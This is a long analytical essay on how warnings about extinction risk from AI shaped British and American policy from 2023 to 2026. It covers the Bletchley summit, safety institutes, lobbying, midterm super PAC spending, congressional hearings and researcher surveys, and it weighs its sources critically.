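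Critics at the time said the government's AI policy had been influenced by effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members work on extinction risks. A government spokesperson disputed this. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher in the movement, said groups like his had petitioned the government for years. He wasn't sure they had got any better at it, but he thought the world had got worse. Clifford told an effective altruist conference in June that playing up apocalyptic risks did not usually work with policymakers.

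The government adopted the campaigners' vocabulary more than their proposals. In July the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, presented the *Frontier AI Regulation* paper to the prime minister's special advisers, according to one of the think tank's memos. The paper explored licensing for the most powerful models. Within months the word "frontier" was in the taskforce's name and defined the summit's scope, but the government did not propose licensing.

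### Bletchley and its institutions

In his speech of 26 October, Sunak acknowledged that some experts thought loss of control would never happen, and he told the public not to lose sleep over it. But he said leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". By his own account, the executives' warnings influenced him. This fits Kayser-Bril's view that the warnings gained their political force because the industry joined in making them, though a prime minister might also reasonably listen to the people who knew the technology best.

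Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He instead announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. He argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The Oxford Martin School's profile *Henry de Zoete* credits de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, with leading the work on both the institute and the summit.

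The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the meeting had put long-term risks at the forefront of the discussion about AI safety. Matthew Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak had reason to be pleased but that voters were unlikely to notice. If Gill was right, the summit does not fit well with the theory that politicians were only following public opinion, though Sunak may have hoped for more credit than he got.

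The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or not, and named "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a possible source. They did not mention extinction. They also affirmed that addressing bias, privacy and fairness was critically important, and agreed that countries should consider the importance of a proportionate, "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Governments used milder language than campaigners had and attached less drastic action to the warning.

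| Date in 2023 | Document | Words for the worst outcome | Action requested or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Pause letter | "loss of control of our civilization" | A halt of at least six months, imposed by governments if necessary |
| 24 May | Joint statement by Sunak and three executives | "existential threats" | Voluntary measures and work with the taskforce |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | "extinction" | "A global priority", without details |
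| October | Sunak's speech | The extinction statement in full, with caveats | A testing institute and an expert panel, but no rush to regulate |
| November | Bletchley Declaration | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared research, national policies based on risk, and further summits |

Some critics worried that overhyped security fears at the summit could turn people against valuable innovations. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* recorded this worry but defended the summit as a very good idea. Aitken had the opposite concern, that extreme risks were a "dangerous distraction" from the harm AI was already doing.

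The expert panel that Sunak proposed led to the International AI Safety Report, and he named Bengio as its chair at Bletchley. An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. The report reviews evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so it can shape how governments understand the problem without committing them to any policy.

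Bengio is the clearest personal link between the warnings and the new institutions. He signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, advised the British taskforce and then chaired the scientific report that governments commissioned. Haas's account of epistemic communities ends with experts taking official posts like these. But Bengio is one scientist, not a community with agreed knowledge, and part of his job as chair was to report where experts disagreed.

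### The American executive path

The White House began earlier and framed the problem differently. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and President Biden joined them briefly. The White House summary of the meeting listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but did not mention extinction. Twenty days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also attended the Downing Street meeting whose official record includes "existential threats". The contrast suggests that governments differed a good deal in what they took from such meetings.

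The extinction statement cannot have prompted the Washington meeting, which took place almost four weeks earlier. The pause letter could have contributed, but so could the popularity of ChatGPT. Critics of the industry also had access to Biden. In June he met a group in San Francisco that included Joy Buolamwini, who studies racial and gender bias in facial recognition.

On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have internal and external testers check new models before release for biological, chemical and cyber risks, for bias, and for the ability to copy themselves, a concern that came from the debate about loss of control. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, which the pause letter had requested. The commitments covered models more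 powerful than those already released, including GPT-4. The pause letter had also used GPT-4 as its threshold, but its signatories wanted work on more powerful models halted, whereas the companies continued that work and promised to test the models.

These overlaps are weaker evidence than the sentence that Sunak and von der Leyen read out. Researchers were working on watermarks before the letter, and anyone who wanted to define the frontier in 2023 would probably have started with GPT-4. Participants' accounts can also point to causes missing from the official record. When Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given Biden plenty more to worry about.

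### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

Both governments that had led the effort were voted out in 2024. Britain's new Labour government said in July that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office.

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping "Safety" from the name. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also raised the charge of regulatory capture, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States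 and Britain refused. Unlike Vance, the British government objected that the text did not do enough to address national security and the practical side of global governance.

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American institute, which Harris had announced the week of the Bletchley summit, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

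Both bodies changed less than their new names suggest. They continued to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, which had been the taskforce's main concern under Hogarth. Critics like Aitken had hoped that less talk of superintelligence would leave more room to address present harms. They gained little, since Britain's institute explicitly gave up work on bias.

The warnings continued, and the first full edition of Bengio's report, which discussed loss of control, came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. But the people in office had changed, which in Kingdon's terms is a shift in the politics stream, and the new leaders preferred to talk about growth and competition. The same warnings had helped to bring about the 2023 summit, but by 2025 the summit no longer had "safety" in its name.

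Britain later set up another AI taskforce under Lord Vallance. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the taskforce's job is to unlock AI's opportunities for growth, prosperity and public services. Ministers had described the earlier taskforce's purpose in much the same way in April 2023, before Hogarth took it over.

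## Money, staff and lobbying on both sides

Donors funded the people who brought the warnings to ministers, and from 2024 companies and investors paid for an organised opposition. Grant records, lobbying registers and election filings give an idea of how much each side spent and whom it approached.

### Donors, fellows and paid videos

Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The most influential were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Moskovitz gives through Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, a hostile 2024 opinion piece,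 notes that the foundation funded the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement.

Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that received money from Open Philanthropy, was paying fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Others with similar support went to AI laboratories, universities and think tanks. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, whom Frazier quotes, think that having members in so many places guarantees the AI safety community a continuing say in the debate. A fellow can explain an unfamiliar subject to a senator day after day, but offices choose their fellows and direct their work, and a senator who already worries about AI is more likely to want one.

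Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so they could profit from rules that favour the company. This supports the view that financial interest is a motive, but Tallinn also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause that would have applied to Anthropic too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who shares the movement's fears, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many of its members risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt those companies.

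The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, got most of its endowment of more than $600 million from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. It now pays people to make videos and other content about AI risk, and has funded 30 such projects since 2025. Its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, which is about 0.2% of the endowment.

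ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has drawn far more views by paying for videos than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million and an episode of the series SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Yet Hank Green, who presented the sponsored episode, says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

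### ControlAI's meetings with British legislators

ControlAI also lobbied legislators directly. Starting in late 2024, its staff cold-emailed them to ask for meetings, where they explained how advanced AI might escape human control and asked the legislators to publicly support a short statement. ControlAI says that by May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures. The statement later passed 100 signatories, including members of several parties. The two figures come from different dates, so dividing one by the other does not give a success rate.

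The statement repeats the warning about extinction and says that superintelligent systems would threaten national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, but the bill stalled anyway. Signing the statement did not commit anyone to a particular bill or vote, and Labour members risked little by signing because their own government had made the promise.

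A hundred signatures is an impressive result for three campaigners, and it shows that they influenced how the issue is framed. It is less clear how much the meetings contributed, because legislators who answer an unsolicited email about AI may already be worried about it. ControlAI could have tested the meetings' effect by emailing a random half of Parliament first and comparing the two halves a few months later.

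We know about these meetings mainly because ControlAI chose to publicise them. Unlike ministers, ordinary members of the British Parliament do not have to publish their meetings with outside organisations.

### The industry's counter-campaign of 2024

By the spring of 2024, the warnings faced organised opposition in Washington. Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta that also involved Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was much more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

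Two members of the House became less worried, or at least less willing to act. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. A year later he said he would need to know exactly which harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, had talked with IBM and its allies for months. He called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said that more of his colleagues now doubted the danger.

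The campaign may have persuaded them, but Lieu's request also fits Haas's point that officials want explanations more than probabilities. Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, might have rejected licensing even without IBM's influence.

The writer in Reason explains the change of mood differently, and argues that the AI safety movement had exploited a political vacuum. Academics and companies, in this account, saw little reason to talk to legislators until California's SB 1047 threatened them in 2024. That may be true of academics, but the large companies had already lobbied over the EU AI Act.

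In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy that emphasised innovation but included a section on safeguards. Observers disagreed about which side had won. Frazier took the safeguards section as a sign of the AI safety community's influence, while the economist Tyler Cowen declared that "AI safety is dead".

### The committees of the 2026 midterms

Both sides set up super PACs for the 2026 midterm elections. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal races as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. The first big one, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that it was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that had spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and to reward allies in both parties.

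The political network Leading the Future wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on federal filings, lists contributions of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna. The network has one committee for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a third that supports data centres. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the political groups, although OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped to conceive Leading the Future.

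Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not be used on elections, but they can cover the nonprofit's other work and so free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's lead super PAC, and several Anthropic researchers made large donations.

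Meta also started its own committee, partly to resist state regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). The Texas Tribune (2026) found that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state races in Texas. Guardrails Alliance, which launched in June 2026 to counter the industry's committees, spent over $1 million against two candidates for Congress, both of whom lost.

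These groups announce larger sums than they report in their filings. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in 2025 and had $70 million left at the end of the year, but NOTUS noted that those figures included nonprofits. The lead committee's report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2026) shows $39.3 million in cash on 1 January. The network later said it had $140 million in commitments, but by late November 2026 its super PACs had reported raising about $81 million.

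### Which side spent more?

According to totals that circulated after the election, advocates of regulation spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. But these totals include items that are hard to compare. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which falls outside federal filings. Public First gave $3 million to another committee, which supported Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, in his run for Congress.

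A fairer comparison uses independent expenditures, which every super PAC must report to the FEC. These are payments for advertisements, mailings and other messages that urge people to vote for or against a named candidate. They exclude overheads, general advertising about AI, and spending on state races. They also exclude transfers between committees, which would count the same money twice. For instance, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) records that Public First spent nothing on candidates directly but passed $2 million to its Democratic sister committee in June 2026.

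The primaries are the best period for comparing the two networks' spending. Sledge counted $50.7 million from both together. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. That leaves $23.3 million for Public First, which matches the total up to 22 October in Citation Needed's *Public First*. By this measure, Leading the Future spent 17% more.

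One race accounts for much of both groups' spending. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, and Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him. In the other primaries, Leading the Future spent almost twice as much as Public First.

The comparison for the whole campaign is slightly less exact because the figures for Public First's two committees have different dates. According to Transformer, its Democratic committee had reported spending $18.5 million by 1 December, but the $7.4 million for its Republican committee dates from 22 October. Together the two spent at least $25.9 million, compared with Leading the Future's $37.3 million. To close the gap, the Republican committee would have had to spend over $11 million in the last days of the campaign, more than it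 had spent until then.

| Spending | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Totals given after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Independent expenditures in the primaries | $27.4 million | $23.3 million |
| The same, without the Bores race | $19.2 million | $10.1 million |
| Independent expenditures in the whole campaign | $37.3 million | At least $25.9 million |

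More than half of what Public First says it spent falls outside the category that outsiders can check most easily. About three-quarters of the money its Democratic committee had raised by the end of September came directly from Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. This lack of disclosure is awkward for a network that campaigns for more transparency from AI companies, though Leading the Future has a nonprofit of the same kind.

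Neither network was enormous by the standards of American elections. In 2026, Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. The AI donors also gave a great deal outside these committees. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to the elections, mostly to Republicans.

### Results in the races they targeted

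At least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won their seats (85%), compared with 10 of the 17 whom Public First supported (59%). But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its support. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

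The expensive races are more informative, and heavy spending did not reliably win them. Bores lost even though his supporters outspent his opponents by $5 million. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's network spent $5.2 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. In Florida, Public First spent $1.6 million to help Scott Singer and oppose another Republican in the same House race. Singer lost to the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported in the primaries. Public First did better in North Carolina, where it spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, who narrowly won her primary.

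Leading the Future's victory over Bores lost it further donations from two backers. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, three times what the network had spent on the race. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### Why money and access do not prove persuasion

Donors usually pick legislators who already agree with them. In 2026 Leading the Future supported Obernolte and other candidates, calling them "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Obernolte opposed licensing two years before he got the money, so the donation will not explain it if he votes against AI regulation in the next Congress. Tiffany Muller, who runs the campaign-finance group End Citizens United, told The Texas Tribune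 that the AI committees are "following signals" when they choose a race.

Donors also support candidates who are likely to win anyway. Both networks supported Kevin Hern, the front-runner for a Senate seat in Oklahoma, who already had Trump's endorsement. Since the networks disagree about how to regulate AI, at least one of them must have been spending money to gain his goodwill or a hearing.

The campaign ads funded by AI super PACs contained little argument about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network praised one candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and another in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters' responses to these messages therefore do not show what they think about superintelligence.

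Some of the candidates later disagreed with their sponsors. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation, which the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah candidate, said that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails.

Much of the contact between lobbyists and officials leaves no public record. American lobbying reports list the client, the subject and the total spent, but not which legislators a lobbyist met or what they said to each other. The Brennan Center, which studies campaign finance, notes that election rules largely do not cover many types of online spending. The super PAC Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. A watchdog alleges that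 this broke disclosure rules.

Gaps in the records can lead people to underestimate the influence of money as well as exaggerate it. A state legislator who watched the attack on Bores might drop an AI bill, and no filing would record that. Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, is confident that the committees will affect how members of Congress vote. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members will fear their voters more than the industry's money, because two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do more harm than good.

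Donors can help block a federal law more easily than they can help pass one. A bill needs majorities in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a president who will not veto it. Leading the Future can succeed by keeping a few senators doubtful, while Public First has to help build a coalition large enough to pass a bill.

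## What was said in hearings and policy texts

Hearings and government reports leave a public record, unlike most private lobbying. Researchers can note which ideas recur in these texts, who voices them and which ideas are missing. This is the most direct way to find out whether legislators describe the problem in the same terms as the warnings.

### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

In 2023 and 2024 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". The subjects ranged from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes, and the witnesses included Altman, Amodei and Bengio. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them by theme, and looked for ideas that witnesses and senators shared.

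She found three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must stay ahead of other countries and build AI that reflects American values. She calls the third "AI nationalism". In her account, industry witnesses put these ideas forward and senators take them up, which makes any attempt to limit AI look pointless or even unpatriotic.

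Leach argues that senators often lose a witness's qualifications and then treat a hope as a proven fact. In her best example, Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI was working on tools that might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that its current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's "yet".

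The example is less conclusive than it looks. Cancer and climate change are common examples of what AI might help with, so Blumenthal may not have got them from Altman. His list also included screening X-rays, which AI systems could already do, so he may have been mixing present and future uses. He introduced the list by saying of AI's benefits that "we haven't really talked about them much". If so, talk of benefits is unlikely to have been crowding out the risks.

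Blumenthal also took the danger seriously, and thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away". But when he mentioned the experts who wanted a pause, he said "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI development to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed the pause letter. The warning had clearly influenced how Blumenthal saw the technology, but he dismissed the pause it called for.

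Leach attributes this to Blumenthal's belief that AI is inevitable, and concludes that neither he nor Altman was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. Her conclusion goes further than her evidence. Blumenthal predicted that a pause would not happen, which is different from opposing one, and he probably wanted more regulation, since he complained about a shortage of law enforcers.

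### Weaknesses in the study

Leach is the paper's only author and mentions no second coder, so we don't know whether another reader would have found the same themes. She also started from a critical theory, based on the work of political theorists Langdon Winner and Steven Lukes, and searched for ideas that rest on faith in technological progress or on the industry's version of the public interest. Because she was searching for industry influence, she was likely to find it. Extinction risk was not one of her themes, so we can't learn from the study how often anyone raised it or how the senators responded.

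Sorting short passages by theme can also remove their context. Russell told the senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which Leach calculates is 222 times the value of the US stock market. She treats this as a claim about benefits. But Russell, who had signed the pause letter, called the sum "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward", which sounds at least partly like an explanation of why companies find it so hard to stop.

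The paper's figures for who testified are inconsistent. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". She counts 21 witnesses in one place, but in another she says that industry representatives were ten of sixteen participants. Her appendix names 21 people, and only eight of them have the technology industry as their sole category. Adding Bengio and Gary Marcus, whom she classes as both academics and industry, brings the number to ten, which is still less than half. Counting everyone with a past or present tie to the industry brings it to 13, or 62%, which is a majority but not an overwhelming one.

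Her quotations also don't show that the senators got their ideas from the witnesses. She quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, as saying that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, and Dally testified at the third. Similarly, Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese AI reinforcing Communist Party values at the first hearing, long before an executive warned the fifth hearing against copying China's regulations. Both senators raised these ideas in the hearings before the witnesses she quotes did, though the industry could have spread them earlier and elsewhere.

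### The language of later hearings

By 2025 some members of Congress were using the vocabulary of the warnings. At a House hearing in June, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said the film's rogue machines were a form of AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, telling a witness that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was currently "one of the largest existential threats". She asked whether any country losing control could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

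The members talked about loss of control in their own questions and speeches, which is good evidence that the warnings influenced how they framed the issue, but much weaker evidence of which policy they wanted. Krishnamoorthi went directly from discussing rogue machines to China's "all-out push to dominate AGI", which he said Congress could not allow. People who signed the pause letter had the same fear but concluded that everyone should stop development.

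Members like these seem to have been unusual. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post from January 2026, used the AI model Claude to score members of Congress on their public statements about AI. It rated about 20 of them, less than 4% of Congress, as "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously. Bernie Sanders was one of them. Most members who talked about AI were thinking about relations with China, and the most conservative were more likely to think only about that. According to a summary from the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026), awareness of AGI did not divide the parties, and existential risk divided them only at the extremes.

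These numbers are rough. Claude found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members, though it may have missed some, and the other members' scores depend on its judgement. The survey also predates the break-ins of July 2026.

### Counting words over time

A simpler approach is to count how often a term appears each year. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) did this for "artificial intelligence" in congressional documents. In the Congress that sat from January 2019 to January 2021, it counted 173 pieces of legislation that dealt with or mentioned AI, 70 committee reports, and 243 reports by Congress's research service, which together were more than triple the previous Congress's total. Attention to AI was therefore growing fast well before the pause letter, and any estimate of how much the warnings contributed to a later increase has to subtract this trend.

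No one seems to have published a comparable series for "AGI", "superintelligence" or "extinction", either for the Congressional Record or for Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. Such a series would be hard to produce because "AGI" stands for adjusted gross income in American tax debates, and politicians who talk about extinction usually mean animals. "Superintelligence" has fewer other meanings, but a simple count would not distinguish a senator who calls it a fantasy from one who wants to ban it. The totals would also depend heavily on the counting rules. The AI Index team, for example, counted an event once however many speakers mentioned AI, and ignored the abbreviation "AI".

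Newspapers are easier to search than hearings and policy texts. Before ChatGPT existed, Fast and Horvitz analyzed 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside growing hopes for healthcare. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, collecting 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. An algorithm represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, then grouped similar words into topics, which the researchers named.

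Existential risk was one of the Twitter topics, with "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out" among its closest terms. Anthis and colleagues also identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of three main debates. So the warnings had a recognisable place in public discussion. But the Twitter data end on 20 April 2023, almost six weeks before the extinction statement. The topic labels may also mislead, since the closest terms to a newspaper topic called "X-risk Campaigns" include "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons", so it probably contains a good deal about killer robots, which is a different cause.

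### What state committees left out

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulating AI* that 31 American states had set up committees on AI and 18 had published reports. They read all 18 reports, nearly all of them from 2023 or later, and scored the discussion of benefits and of risks in each sector, such as health or education, as absent, brief or substantial. Benefits scored higher than risks. In health, for example, benefits scored 23 points and risks 17, out of a possible 36. The reports mentioned no risks in agriculture.

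Migineishvili and colleagues then compared the risks in the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks from 65 documents, mostly research literature.

| Risk | Share of research documents that mention it | Share of state reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| AI that works worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
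| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 48% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The 16% is more likely to be right, since it corresponds to three reports out of 18, while no whole number of reports comes to 13%.)

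The zero is striking because the researchers counted even passing mentions. But the comparison favours the research documents, which the repository included because they classify AI's risks. Ten of the committees wanted to use AI to improve government services and eleven wanted economic growth. A committee considering chatbots for a benefits office, for example, has little reason to discuss a machine takeover.

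Reports that ignored rogue AI paid attention to discrimination but mostly neglected environmental damage and the concentration of power. If talk of extinction were the main thing distracting officials from present harms, as some complain, these reports should have covered such harms thoroughly. At least in the states, something else must have kept the neglected subjects out, possibly the choice of advisers. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and only three from civic groups.

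### Inevitability, with and without the warnings

Migineishvili and colleagues found that the possibility of slowing or refusing AI was "largely absent" from the state reports. New Jersey's committee considered the argument for waiting until people understood generative AI better, but said the learning curve was "too steep to allow delay". This evidence, from different researchers using different texts, supports Leach's finding about inevitability.

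Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for the same idea among people who try to influence policy. They compared a statement of the danger by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute founded by Timnit Gebru. For each text, they examined the future it describes, whose values it favours, the role it gives to science, and how much control it attributes to people. The three texts differ on almost everything, but Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all of them are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its solution.

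I think this stretches the word "determinism" too far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international "off switch" for AI development, and DAIR insists that people can refuse to build a harmful system. Someone who predicts disaster unless we act believes that we can act. Blumenthal's remark about the pause was closer to determinism, since he doubted that a pause was possible. The study also used only one text for each group, so we can't infer from it how common any of these views are.

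The warnings probably didn't create governments' belief that AI is inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research from 2022, the year before the pause letter, in which Bareis and Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. People who called for a pause in 2023 were asking officials to give up an assumption the officials already held.

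### Why the texts cannot reveal decisions

Anthis and colleagues suggest that a warning can lose its most important part, the call for regulation, as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" becomes "superintelligence is coming", which may excite investors and speed up the work that the speaker wanted to slow down. Their example is Altman's 2023 statement that Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for years, was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman's own "yet" was lost in a similar way between two Senate hearings. The mechanism is plausible, but Anthis and colleagues say they did not measure how such messages affect AI development.

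Coding a text can show which terms legislators use for a problem, but not whether they would have acted differently without the warnings. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how the ideas they describe reach policymakers, and they recommend interviews to find out. Public statements also do not always reveal motives. A senator who wants export controls on chips for commercial reasons may find it useful to talk about rogue AI.

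What officials leave out is also a poor guide to what a government will do. California's 2023 report on generative AI, produced under an executive order, was among the 18 that never mentioned AI pursuing goals of its own. Two years later California enacted SB 53, whose findings include a concern about loss of control. The report came from the executive branch, so its omission did not show what the legislature, which wrote the law, would do.

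## Three forecasts and how they were used

A forecast is easier to trace than a general warning because people repeat its number or date. AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the scenario *AI 2027* and Dario Amodei's prediction about office jobs all reached people in power, often without the conditions originally attached to them.

### The survey behind "experts say"

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. The group's *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives the response rate as 15%.

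The quoted answers estimate the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent who expects humanity to survive under machine rule could still answer 90%. AI Impacts also randomly assigns respondents different wordings of the question. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) lists the results.

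| Cause named in the question | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
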